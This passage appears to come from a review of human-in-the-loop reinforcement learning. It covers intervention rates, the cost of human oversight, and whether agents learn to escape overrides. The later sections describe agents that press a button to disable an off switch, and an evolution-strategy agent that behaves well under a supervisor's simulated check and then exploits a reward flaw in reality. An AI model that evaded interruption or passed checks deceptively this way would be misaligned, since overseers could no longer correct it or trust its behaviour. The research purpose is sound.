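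RECAP lets the model learn from its own poor attempts, which HG-DAgger discards. Amin and colleagues report that it more than doubled hourly completions on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

These are the company's own results. The gains come from practice and corrections together, so they do not show how much the corrections contributed. Unlike HIL-SERL, RECAP updates the model only between rounds of data collection. *Physical AI* notes that this makes it possible to check each new version on the robot before using it to collect more data.

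### Comparing the results

The tasks differ too much to rank the results, but the studies can be compared by the effort each required and how its finished policy performed on its own. RECAP does not fit in the table because its main results are relative improvements and long demonstrations.

| Study | Task | Training time | Human effort | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and colleagues | Follow a 250-metre lane | 15 minutes | Driver on board throughout | Whole road, no takeovers |
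| Goecks and colleagues | Land a simulated quadrotor | 20 episodes | About 2.5 minutes of control | 90% |
| Luo and colleagues, HIL-SERL | 12 robot-arm tasks | 1 to 6 hours per task | Total not reported | 100% on each task |
| Peng and colleagues, PVP4Real | Cross a corridor, follow a person | Under 15 minutes per run | About 7 minutes of supervision | 80–100% |

The training times are hard to compare because they cover different work. HIL-SERL's hours do not include recording demonstrations and building the reward classifier, while PVP4Real needed no such preparation. Kendall and colleagues had already tuned their algorithm in a simulator. Human effort is also hard to compare, because watching a robot is different work from controlling it.

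Failures during training are even less comparable. HIL-SERL loses a few seconds when an insertion fails, whereas a car that leaves its lane needs a driver to prevent an accident. The success rate at the end of training does not measure how many dangerous moments occurred along the way.

### Why a falling intervention rate is weak evidence

Many studies plot the intervention rate and treat its decline as a sign of learning. But the rate depends on the human as well as the robot. Leaving aside unnecessary takeovers, it is

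intervention rate = share of steps that need correcting × share of those that the human corrects.

Suppose a robot initially needs correcting on 20% of steps and the human responds to 90% of them, which gives an intervention rate of 18%. If the rate later falls to 6%, the robot may now need correcting on fewer than 7% of steps. But the rate would fall just as far if the robot had not improved and the human responded to only 30% of its mistakes, perhaps because they had grown tired or become used to behaviour that seemed alarming at first.

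Operators may also choose to intervene less. Luo and colleagues report gradually reducing their interventions as the robot's success rate rose, so the decline in HIL-SERL's intervention rate was partly their own decision. The decline is still convincing as part of their evidence, because the robots also became faster and succeeded in separate tests.

The robot can also lower its intervention rate by becoming passive, like the HACO car that never left its starting point. Kendall and colleagues feared that a car would learn to avoid right turns, which would be harder to spot because the car would still drive long distances.

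The takeover rate also depends on how difficult the task is. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a real vehicle's takeover rate fell between 10,000 and 40,000 training steps. It jumped at around 50,000 steps, when the researchers added pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, then fell again by 60,000 steps. The earlier low rate did not show how well the vehicle would handle traffic it had not yet encountered.

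Success rates recorded during training include attempts that the human rescued, so Luo and colleagues warn that HG-DAgger's training curves probably overstate its ability.

Testing the finished policy without human help avoids most of these problems. Goecks and colleagues did this with 100 landings per policy, Luo and colleagues with 100 attempts at most tasks, and Peng and colleagues with 20 attempts at each test. *ReF-HIL* also includes evaluations with no human intervention. Kendall and colleagues could not safely take the driver out of the car, so they counted every takeover in the final test as a failure. Their result still depends on how soon the driver chose to step in.

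## What does human oversight cost, and can the learner decide when to ask for it?

In human-gated training, a person has to keep watching even during long stretches when nothing goes wrong. Several robot-gated schemes, in which the robot decides when to ask for help, have greatly reduced this workload in experiments, but a robot can ask for help only with problems it detects.

### Why a safer agent makes its Blocker costlier to train

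Saunders and colleagues estimated how long a person must watch an agent to collect enough examples for a Blocker. If each observation takes the person t seconds, N observations take t × N seconds. Most of them are safe. If the agent attempts one catastrophe per ρ observations and the Blocker needs N_cat examples of attempts, the person has to watch ρ × N_cat observations. The total time is therefore

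C = t × ρ × N_cat.

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples. Multiplying these gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, of human time.

After 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone and tried to enter it only about once in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, perhaps because it had trained on a similar game, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds. That is about 111 days without a break, or 333 working days of eight hours.

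The careful agent is about 600 times safer, but its Blocker takes 600 times as long to train because the Blocker learns from attempted catastrophes, and a careful agent attempts few. Researchers might still want the Blocker, since caution learned in one game may not carry over perfectly to another.

Catastrophes that are hard to reach cause the same difficulty. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent can die by walking off ledges in many rooms, and algorithms of the time needed perhaps 100 million frames to reach all of them. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would need at least a year to oversee those frames.

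Having the human work faster helps only a little. Even at the assumed human limit of 0.1 seconds per observation, someone would have to watch the careful Pong agent continuously for two weeks. Reducing the other two factors could save more time. A Blocker that learned from 12 examples instead of 120 would cut the time by 90%. Researchers could also start with an agent that seeks out catastrophes, so that the human blocks many attempts early on.

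### Watching, switching, correcting and resetting

The Pong formula measures only the time spent watching. A person who supervises a robot may also have to switch attention from other work, correct the robot's movements and reset the scene after a failure. A scheme that reduces one of these demands can increase another.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, define the human's burden per episode as

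B = C × (L + I).

Here C is the number of times control passes to the human, L is the time lost in switching there and back, and I is the average number of steps the human then controls. For example, four takeovers of 5 steps each, with 10 steps lost to switching each time, add up to 60 steps. One takeover of 40 steps comes to 50, although the human is in control for twice as long.

This formula leaves out watching and resetting. It therefore suits comparisons between robot-gated schemes, where the human doesn't have to watch, but it understates the human effort that human-gated schemes require.

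### ThriftyDAgger: asking when a state is unfamiliar or risky

ThriftyDAgger learns by imitation and requests a takeover when a situation is novel or risky. It measures novelty by disagreement within an ensemble, much like HG-DAgger's doubt score. A novelty test alone would miss some risks, because a robot may have seen a narrow opening many times and still be likely to jam a part in it.

The system estimates risk by training a Q-function to predict the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal if it continues with its own policy. The training target is 1 when the robot reaches the goal and γ times the next step's estimate otherwise. Risk is one minus the predicted probability.

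The user sets an intervention budget, such as 1% of steps, and the system places each threshold so that that share of the states the robot has visited lies above it. The system returns control to the robot only when the robot's proposed action is close to the human's and the risk is below the median. This stricter condition keeps control from switching rapidly back and forth.

Hoque and colleagues compared ThriftyDAgger with HG-DAgger and two earlier robot-gated methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger. SafeDAgger hands control to the human when it predicts that the robot's action will differ from the human's. LazyDAgger adds a stricter condition for returning control to the robot. Each method trained a simulated arm for 10,000 steps to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. The human steps below exclude the initial demonstrations, and the final column comes from 100 attempts without help.

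| Method | Takeovers | Steps under human control | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger's budget limits how often the robot requests help but not how long the human then has to work. Interruptions were rare, but takeovers averaged about 49 steps, so the human controlled the robot for 42% of training. Under the burden formula, ThriftyDAgger's burden is lower than SafeDAgger's only if each switch wastes more than about 10 steps.

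The longer takeovers also gave ThriftyDAgger more than twice as many new human examples as HG-DAgger, which may explain part of its higher success rate. But the amount of data cannot explain all of it, because a version without the novelty trigger collected 2,555 human steps, also more than HG-DAgger, and succeeded in only 49% of attempts. A version without the risk trigger also reached 49%.

On a block-stacking task, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger performed almost equally, succeeding in 52% and 56% of attempts respectively. On a real surgical robot routing a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10. ThriftyDAgger's main advantage over HG-DAgger is therefore that nobody has to watch for the right moment to take over.

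### One person serving several robots

Not having to watch the robots matters most when one person supervises several of them. Hoque and colleagues asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots on the ring task. Under the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a chime announced a request for help, and robots that needed help waited in a queue. Under HG-DAgger, participants had no card game and watched all three robots at once. Each session lasted 350 steps.

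| Method | Takeovers | Human steps | Seconds spent steering | Card pairs found | Tasks the robots completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 533 | – | 5.1 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 448 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 415 | 20.9 | 5.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 365 | 33.0 | 9.2 |

With ThriftyDAgger, people steered for less time, found more card pairs and helped the robots complete more tasks. They also rated ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger as less mentally demanding and less frustrating than HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. Under HG-DAgger they struggled to keep track of three robots, and under SafeDAgger they felt that the robots kept requesting help in very similar situations.

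Under HG-DAgger, participants did more work than their steering time suggests, because they had to stay attentive for the whole session. Sessions averaged 793 seconds, partly because the computer took longer to display all three robots.

Even with ThriftyDAgger, the human was steering on about half of the steps, or 17% per robot. At that rate, six robots would occupy one person completely, even if switching between them took no time. In practice the limit would be lower, because several robots sometimes need help at once. Each robot in the study already stood idle for an average of 26 of the 350 steps. Waiting was harmless in this task, but it would be dangerous for a car that requests help at speed.

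### Learning when a human would have stepped in

Disagreement among policies is only a rough sign of danger. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, give an example from MetaDrive in which the car in front suddenly turned right. The human judged that intervention was necessary, but disagreement among the policies in the ensemble stayed below the threshold for requesting help. Later, the same measure triggered a request for help on a curve the agent could already handle.

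Their Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) instead learns a proxy Q-function that should be high where a human would intervene. AIM pushes the value of each recorded human action towards −1, then compares that action with the one the current policy would take in the same state. If the squared distance between the two exceeds a tolerance, AIM pushes the value of the policy's action towards +1. As in PVP, Q-learning spreads these values to earlier states, which is meant to let the agent request help before it makes a mistake.

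The labels change as the policy improves. If the agent used to accelerate towards a cone and now brakes as the human did, its new action no longer gets +1, so the agent becomes less likely to request help there. AIM requests help when the value is above the 95th percentile of the values in states the agent has visited, and returns control when the agent's action is close enough to the human's. A human has to watch only the first two episodes.

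AIM's driving agent succeeded in 82% of test episodes, close to the 84% of the expert it learned from. ThriftyDAgger reached 58%, HG-DAgger 61% and PVP 62%. Every method had 2,000 steps of the expert's time. For human-gated methods, the researchers counted the time the expert spent watching, so those methods trained for only 2,000 steps in total. For AIM, they counted only takeovers, so it trained for 7,700. This is a fair way to count the expert's time if nobody needs to watch the remaining steps, which was the case in the simulator but would not be in a real car.

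The "experts" in the AIM experiments were trained neural networks, which never tire and always act consistently. Cai and colleagues ran no user study, so AIM's effect on human workload can only be inferred from step counts.

Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, tested a different approach with real people. In agent-gated shared autonomy (AGSA), a separate gating agent watches the learner and calls the human when a takeover has a higher estimated long-term value than leaving the learner in control.

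After each call, the human judges whether the moment was worth interrupting, controls the system for a few steps, and compares those steps with their previous takeover. The gating agent learns from both judgements. The idea is that people find it easier to compare two short stretches of driving than to drive perfectly. The learner is trained with the same intervention penalty as in RLIF and does not copy the human.

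The participants were students with little or no experience with the driving simulator, and the researchers added random delays and speed changes to make control harder. They trained each method for 20,000 steps.

| Measure | PVP | RLIF | AGSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that involved the human | 20,000 | 20,000 | 7,900 |
| Safety violations in training | 64 | 63 | 51 |
| Success in test | 17% | 19% | 40% |
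| Concentration required, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Anxiety, out of 5 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 2.0 |

AGSA needed the least attention and produced the best driver, although that driver still failed in most test episodes. The driver averaged 5.8 safety violations per test episode, compared with 3.9 for RLIF, perhaps partly because it drove further. Xue and colleagues attribute participants' lower anxiety partly to their no longer being directly responsible for safety violations. That responsibility moved to a gating agent, under which the car still committed 51 violations.

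### Asking for a reset

In some tasks, correcting the robot takes little time, and most of the work is restoring the scene. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studies robots that get into irreversible states, for example by knocking an object off a table. The robot can't learn anything more about the task until somebody puts the object back. Standard reinforcement learning avoids this problem by resetting the scene every few hundred steps, whether or not it needs resetting.

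The PAINT method trains a classifier to estimate whether the robot can still get back to where it started. When the estimated probability falls below 0.5, the robot requests a reset. The human restores the scene and labels the states the robot visited since the last reset.

Labelling a recording takes few questions because an irreversible state can only lead to other irreversible states. The human first judges the middle of the recording. If the object was still on the table then, all earlier states were reversible too, so the next question is about the second half. Halving the remaining stretch each time finds when the object fell in about 10 questions for 1,000 steps, or 15 for 25,000.

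The learning algorithm assigns every irreversible state a reward slightly below the lowest ordinary reward, and the agent receives it at every step from then on. If ordinary rewards run from 0 to 1, this reward is −0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, then the value of falling into such a state is −0.1/(1 − 0.99), or −10. The agent is therefore penalized for being stuck, not for requesting help.

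In simulation, PAINT needed 80 resets to learn to move a mug and 124 to learn to insert a peg, or roughly one per 25,000 steps. On these tasks it used up to 15 times fewer resets than earlier methods. It still required human work, because it also needed 1,021 labels for the mug task and 2,083 for the peg task. The experiments did not include a real robot or measure how long a reset took.

PAINT reduces how much a person has to watch the agent, but it does not prevent accidents, because it requests help only once an object seems to have fallen. It therefore suits mistakes that a person can easily fix, such as a dropped mug, better than those that cause serious harm, such as an injured pedestrian.

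### Replacing most of the human's interventions

A system can also get help from another program. *UniIntervene++* trains a scheduler that chooses among three ways to control a robot arm. The scheduler can leave the learning policy in control, steer the arm back towards the path of a successful demonstration, or run a program built from standard movements for the task. The last two are available only when the system can find a suitable path or plan.

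The scheduler's reward is the task reward minus a fixed penalty for each call to the automated helpers and a penalty for the time used. But if the helpers are reliable at first, the scheduler could keep calling them and never test whether the policy has improved. The system therefore sets periods when the policy must act without them. It lengthens these periods after repeated good progress and shortens them after the arm strays too far or a safety stop occurs.

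The researchers trained a real robot arm on five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. They compared their system with HIL-SERL, the original UniIntervene, and AutoSERL, which uses one demonstration to guide exploration and recover from failures.

| Method | Average success | Average human intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
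| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

HIL-SERL's intervention rate of 54% gives an idea of how much human work its developers leave out when they report that intervention falls. UniIntervene++ removed almost all of that work without lowering average success, though the original UniIntervene was slightly better at wiping a whiteboard.

But the scheduler never decides whether to call the human. Human takeover is a safety override outside the scheduler, so somebody still has to notice when it is needed. The 0.8% intervention rate measures only how often people steered the arm, and they may have watched for much longer. The automated help also required a demonstration, estimates of object positions, and task-specific movements.

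### Dangers that trigger no request

Saunders and colleagues require any algorithm that decides when to call a human to have no false negatives. For every new kind of catastrophe, it must either block the action itself or make sure that a human is watching.

The ring experiment shows how far a robot-gated scheme can fall short of that standard. After training, Hoque and colleagues let each robot request help during 20 further attempts. LazyDAgger succeeded in only 11 and SafeDAgger in 17, although a human was available throughout. Under HG-DAgger, where the human decided when to intervene, all 20 succeeded. The robots could therefore probably have avoided most of the failures by asking in time or keeping the human in control for longer.

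ThriftyDAgger also succeeded in all 20 attempts, and in all 15 on the surgical robot. These results are good for inserting parts, but 20 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 14%, so they are far too little evidence to rely on the method for preventing catastrophes.

Setting a budget for requests creates a further problem, because a threshold at the 99th percentile picks out the 1% of states that look worst, whether 1% or 10% are dangerous. If a robot moves to a harder site, it will at first ask for help more often. But ThriftyDAgger recalculates its thresholds after every episode, so as difficult states fill the record, the thresholds rise and requests fall back towards the budget. The number of requests then depends on how available the human is, even if the site remains just as dangerous.

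An agent that learns from human judgements when to ask for help can still miss dangers. Participants in the AGSA experiment judged only the requests that the gating agent made, so their feedback could directly correct false alarms but not missed dangers. AIM has examples only from states where the expert was in control, so its estimate for a new kind of danger is an extrapolation. PAINT's developers acknowledge that if irreversible states first appear late in training, the classifier may mistake them for reversible ones and greatly delay the next request.

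As one safeguard, Saunders and colleagues propose blocking any action that seems to lead somewhere new and having a human review it later. If the system can safely wait, nobody has to watch it constantly. This still requires a reliable test for what is new, and it would not help a car that has to act immediately. Another safeguard is to have a human watch some of the periods when the system doesn't ask for help, which would at least measure how many dangers it misses.

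### What a price on asking teaches

ThriftyDAgger and AIM use a rule outside the robot's policy to decide when to ask for help, so the policy is not rewarded for asking less often. The incentives change if asking is an action that the agent learns to choose for reward.

Suppose an agent loses 100 points for a failure and 4 points for a request for help, and help always prevents the failure. The agent then gains from asking whenever the chance of failure is above 4%. This threshold is sensible if the two penalties match the real damage and the value of the human's time. But if a failure would really do 1,000 points of damage, the human would want the agent to ask whenever the risk is above 0.4%, and the agent will still take risks between 0.4% and 4% without asking.

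The agent also has to learn how likely a failure is. Suppose the true chance is 10%, which is high enough to make asking worthwhile. If the agent tries ten times without help, it has a 35% chance of seeing no failures, and it may conclude that asking isn't worthwhile. Later failures would correct the estimate, but an overseer can't allow them if they would be catastrophic. An agent that always asks never finds out what it could have done alone. In UniIntervene++, the agent works without help for stretches, which provides that evidence but risks some failures.

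An agent has even less incentive to ask for help when only requests are penalized and a human will step in anyway. Its best course may then be to carry on and wait for rescue. The published reward for the scheduler in UniIntervene++ penalizes automated help but not human overrides, so in principle the scheduler has an incentive to wait. The very low intervention rate suggests that the scheduler did not exploit this much. If requests increased the agent's reward, they would instead encourage it to seek rescue, as in Peng and colleagues' preliminary experiment.

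Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, examine when such incentives can benefit the human. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act on its own or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. If the agent asks and the human is overseeing, the human can correct the action or shut the system down. The main result applies to Markov potential games, in which a single function tracks what each player gains by changing strategy. In these games, under a further assumption about how the human values outcomes, if the agent benefits from acting more independently, doing so cannot make the human worse off.

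In their gridworld simulation, the agent and the human learned separately, but their roles became complementary: the agent asked and the human oversaw where there was danger. They avoided safety violations that the researchers had introduced after the agent's original training. The result shows that an agent that learns when to ask does not necessarily learn to stop asking. But the guarantee excludes the case in which the agent avoids the penalty for asking while the human bears a loss that the agent's reward doesn't count. Designers would have to establish that their own rewards meet the guarantee's conditions, and mistakes made while learning may do more harm outside a gridworld.

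## Does the learning algorithm determine whether an agent adapts to being overridden?

The learning algorithm only partly determines whether an agent adapts to being overridden. With the same reward and overseer, one algorithm can produce an agent that ignores overrides, while another produces an agent that works around them. But the result also depends on which action the software records after an override, and on whether the agent ever gets to carry out the actions that the overseer blocks.

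*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half of the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it gets no reward. Going out for a box therefore yields only 0.5 on average, and a robot that maximises its reward will stay indoors, although nobody meant the interruptions to change its job.

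Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own behaviour instead of a feature of the world. They call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as well as possible assuming nobody will interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions. The robot would then value a successful trip at 1 and keep going out, however often someone had to carry it back.

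### A model in which the executed action can change

Langlois and Everitt generalise this idea in their Modified-Action Markov Decision Process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The new model adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without an overseer, this equals π(a | s), the probability that the policy chooses a in state s.

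Suppose a driving policy accelerates 50% of the time, brakes 30% and steers 20%. If the overseer forbids acceleration and makes the policy choose again, the car brakes 60% of the time and steers 40%. P_A can also depend on what the policy would do in other states, so the model covers an overseer who tests the policy in a simulator, or inspects its neural network, before letting it act.

Langlois and Everitt define two incentives that can lead an agent to escape overrides. An adversarial state incentive favours policies that move to states where overrides restrict them less, for example by disabling an off switch. An adversarial policy incentive favours policies that avoid triggering an override in the current state, for example by behaving well during the overseer's tests. Either incentive arises only if the learning algorithm responds to the extra reward that such policies earn.

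### What each learning rule assumes about the next action

Sarsa, another standard algorithm, differs from Q-learning only in how it values the next state. Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best action there, whereas Sarsa uses the agent's actual next action. When an overseer can override the agent, the action its policy chooses may differ from the one executed. Langlois and Everitt therefore distinguish virtual Sarsa, which draws the next action from the agent's policy, from empirical Sarsa, which uses the executed action.

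In an invented example, a car is about to reach a state where its policy always overtakes. Overtaking there has a value of 10, but the overseer always makes the car brake instead, which has a value of 4. The current reward is 0 and γ is 0.9.

| Learning rule | Next action it assumes | Target in the example | Incentive to escape overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The highest-valued action | 9 | None |
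| Virtual Sarsa | The policy's choice | 9 | None |
| Empirical Sarsa | The executed action | 3.6 | State only |
| Direct reward maximisation | None, because it compares whole policies | – | State and policy |

The proof for Q-learning is short. Once learning has settled, its values satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where R is the reward, E averages over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions available there. P_A does not appear in this equation, which is exactly the one for a world without an overseer. It has only one solution, so the agent learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever overrode it.

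The argument for virtual Sarsa is similar. Its equation also leaves out P_A because it takes the next action from the unmodified policy. By a standard theorem, a policy that always chooses the best action according to its own correctly estimated values is optimal. Virtual Sarsa therefore ends up with the same policy as Q-learning.

Empirical Sarsa gives each state the value that the agent and the overseer achieve together, so it learns to avoid states where overrides will reduce its reward. But when it picks an action, it compares actions as though its choice were certain to be executed, so it accounts for later overrides but not for a possible override of the current action.

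Empirical Sarsa may also never settle on a policy. In Langlois and Everitt's counterexample, action 1 is always worth 2 and action 2 is always worth −2. Action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again, but if the agent is certain to choose action 3, the environment replaces it with action 2. As long as the agent is less than certain, action 3 is worth more than 2, so the agent learns to choose it more often. Once the agent is certain, action 3 is worth only 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, and the agent should choose something else.

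An algorithm that maximises reward directly, such as an evolution strategy, makes no assumption about how a chosen action becomes an executed one. It tries variations of a complete policy and keeps those with the highest total reward, so the best policy it can find accounts for every effect of the overseer. This kind of search usually needs far more data because it ignores the step-by-step structure of the task.

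### A supervisor who checks the agent in simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested the four rules in a small environment called Simulation-Oversight. The agent first chooses whether to perform a task in simulation or in reality. In 10% of cases, the environment sends it to the other one, so every agent experiences both. The agent can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In simulation, honest completion earns 0 and exploitation earns 1. In reality, they earn 2 and 3, respectively. The agent can also abort, which earns −3.

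When the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort. The supervisor does not check what the agent is about to do in reality.

The researchers trained 100 agents with each rule, and all 100 learned the same policy. The expected returns in the table follow from the rewards and the 10% chance of a switch.

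| Learning rule | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest completion, for comparison | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

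The Q-learning agent reaches reality 90% of the time and has to abort, so its average return is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1, or −2.6. It estimates that return as 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1, or 2.8. Further failures do not correct the estimate, because the software attributes each −3 to aborting rather than to trying to exploit the flaw.

An agent trained with Empirical Sarsa learns that entering reality leads to an abort, so it chooses the simulation, where nobody intervenes. It would earn more by completing the simulated task honestly and then going to reality. But in the simulation, exploiting earns 1 and completing the task earns 0, and the learning rule has no way to credit honest behaviour in the simulation with preventing an override in reality.

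The evolution strategy does find this connection. It gives up 1 point in the simulation, passes the check and exploits the flaw in reality for 3. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well under observation so that its overseer will let it act where more is at stake. The evolution strategy does this without planning, because the search keeps the policies that earn the most.

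The researchers consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the best of the four algorithms, even though they receive the least reward. Both openly try to exploit the flaw, which shows the overseer that the reward function needs fixing, whereas the algorithm that receives the most reward hides the flaw.

This preference makes sense only while someone is watching and can repair the reward. If the supervisor left, the Q-learning agent would immediately exploit the flaw and actually earn its 2.8. Ignoring overrides makes an agent's faults easier to see but does not correct them. The case for an agent that ignores overrides is stronger when the reward is sound, because the agent then learns to do the task well without depending on its supervisor.

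### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) had already partly tested the idea with deep neural networks. It introduced a set of small test environments, including one with an off switch. The agent has to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. Its direct route passes through a cell where there is a 50% chance that an interruption freezes it until the episode ends after 100 steps. It can prevent this by taking a detour to press a button that disables the interruption.

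*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the task, gives the direct route as 8 steps and the detour via the button as 12. An uninterrupted agent earns 42 on the direct route and 38 on the detour. But a frozen agent ends the episode at about −100, which lowers the direct route's average to about −29. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore has a strong reason to press the button.

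*AI Safety Gridworlds* reports results for two deep-learning agents trained for a million steps. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an off-policy algorithm based on Q-learning, did not. Rainbow ignored the interruptions only after the researchers changed its software to record the executed action instead of the proposed one.

A second environment shows the drawback of ignoring overrides. A flask of whisky on the way to a gold coin gives the agent 5 extra points, but after drinking it the agent acts at random most of the time and struggles to reach the coin. Rainbow drank the whisky because Q-learning values the next state as if the agent could still walk straight to the coin. When the researchers replaced Rainbow's Q-learning update rule with Sarsa's, the agent learned to avoid the flask.

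*AI Safety Gridworlds* attributed these results to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning, but Langlois and Everitt show that this is not the deciding factor. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, yet in their versions of the two tasks it behaved like Q-learning, leaving the button alone and drinking the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy pressed the button and avoided the whisky. No learning rule did the right thing in both tasks, because each rule either accounts for changes to the agent's actions or does not.

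A small change to a deep-learning algorithm can also move it from one group to the other. Many versions of Q-learning use multi-step returns, which add up several real rewards before turning to an estimate. With three steps, the target is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³ max Q.

The rewards r₁ and r₂ come from what the agent actually did next, including anything that an overseer or the whisky made it do. With this setting on, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky, so the researchers switched the setting off for their comparison. A developer who turned it on to speed up learning could unintentionally produce an agent that adapts to overrides.

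The propositions do not cover policy-gradient methods, a family that includes A2C and the widely used PPO. Langlois and Everitt tested a simple one, REINFORCE, in a task with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, where the environment tended to execute the actions to which the policy gave the lowest probability. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the action worth 1 and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to favour the action worth −1 and averaged 0.55. Unlike the others, REINFORCE split its choices almost equally between the actions worth 1 and 0, and it averaged −0.54. The researchers leave an explanation to future work.

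The propositions also don't predict how a language model will act when it reads a description of the environment and chooses its moves. Researchers now use the off-switch task for such agents too, in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026).

### Why the record matters as much as the rule

If the software records the action the agent proposed rather than the one carried out, an override looks to the agent like part of the environment. In the off-switch task, the record would show that trying to move left from a certain cell often leaves the agent stuck. A Q-learning agent would treat this like any other obstacle and learn to press the button.

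Designers can sometimes use this to get the right behaviour in both tasks. They can record the executed action after an interruption, so that the agent ignores the interruption, and the proposed action after damage such as the whisky's, so that the agent learns to avoid the damage. This requires the change to the action to depend only on the policy's choices in the current state. It would not work in Simulation-Oversight, where an override in reality depends on what the policy does in the simulation.

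Ignoring overrides may reduce performance. Krasowski and colleagues compared the four possible ways to record an override on a simulated quadrotor that had to hold its position. They used five deep-learning algorithms, with ten training runs each, and a program that overrode every action it could not prove safe. Recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides. When the program replaced unsafe actions with unrelated safe ones, recording the executed action made performance worse, especially with PPO, an on-policy algorithm.

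The best-performing record was therefore one that makes agents adapt to overrides. That is harmless in this experiment because the safety check is mathematically proven and stays in place, so an agent can avoid overrides only by proposing safe actions. With a human overseer or a learned Blocker, an agent could also avoid them by finding unsafe actions that the overseer misses.

Recording the proposed action without a penalty causes a different problem. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, study filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. If the highest safe speed is 1, for example, proposals of 1.1 and 5 both become 1 and earn the same reward. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer 1.1 to 5, although 5 would be much more dangerous if someone removed the filter.

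Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. If the penalty were 0.1 points per unit of speed, the two proposals would lose 0.01 and 0.4 points, so training would push the agent back towards the safe range.

They also examine making the filter part of the policy, so that the learning algorithm can calculate how changing the proposal would change the executed action. For proposals of 1.1 and 5, a small change has no effect, so the agent can't learn anything from this calculation. In their experiments, aliasing harmed this approach more than it harmed the approach that treats the filter as part of the environment. With suitable corrections to the training objective, making the filter part of the policy worked as well as the other approach or better in a range of tasks.

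An intervention penalty can make an agent adapt even when the software records executed actions. The proof for Q-learning assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the executed action, but a penalty depends on whether the overseer stepped in. HIRL used a penalty to discourage the agent from proposing blocked actions. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies one at the first step of each takeover so that the agent learns to avoid states that lead to takeovers.

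What the agent learns depends on which action receives the penalty. Suppose the agent proposes to accelerate towards a wall and the overseer brakes. If the software records "brake, −10", the agent learns that braking in front of a wall is bad and learns nothing about accelerating.

### The actions an overseer never allows

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa require every action to be executed in every state infinitely often. Random exploration doesn't guarantee this, because an overseer may block an action every time the agent tries it. An agent that stores its values in a table will then keep that action's initial value. If the value of accelerating towards the wall starts at 0 and braking turns out to be worth −1, the agent will keep proposing to accelerate forever. If the value of accelerating starts at −5, the agent will seem cautious, though it has learned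 nothing about the wall. A neural network would estimate the value from similar states, and the estimate could be too high or too low.

Simulation-Oversight met the condition only because its agents took random actions 10% of the time. After a Q-learning agent had learned to exploit the flaw in simulation, it happened to be doing something else during about 7% of the supervisor's checks. In those cases, the supervisor let it act in reality, where it could learn that exploiting the flaw actually earned 3.

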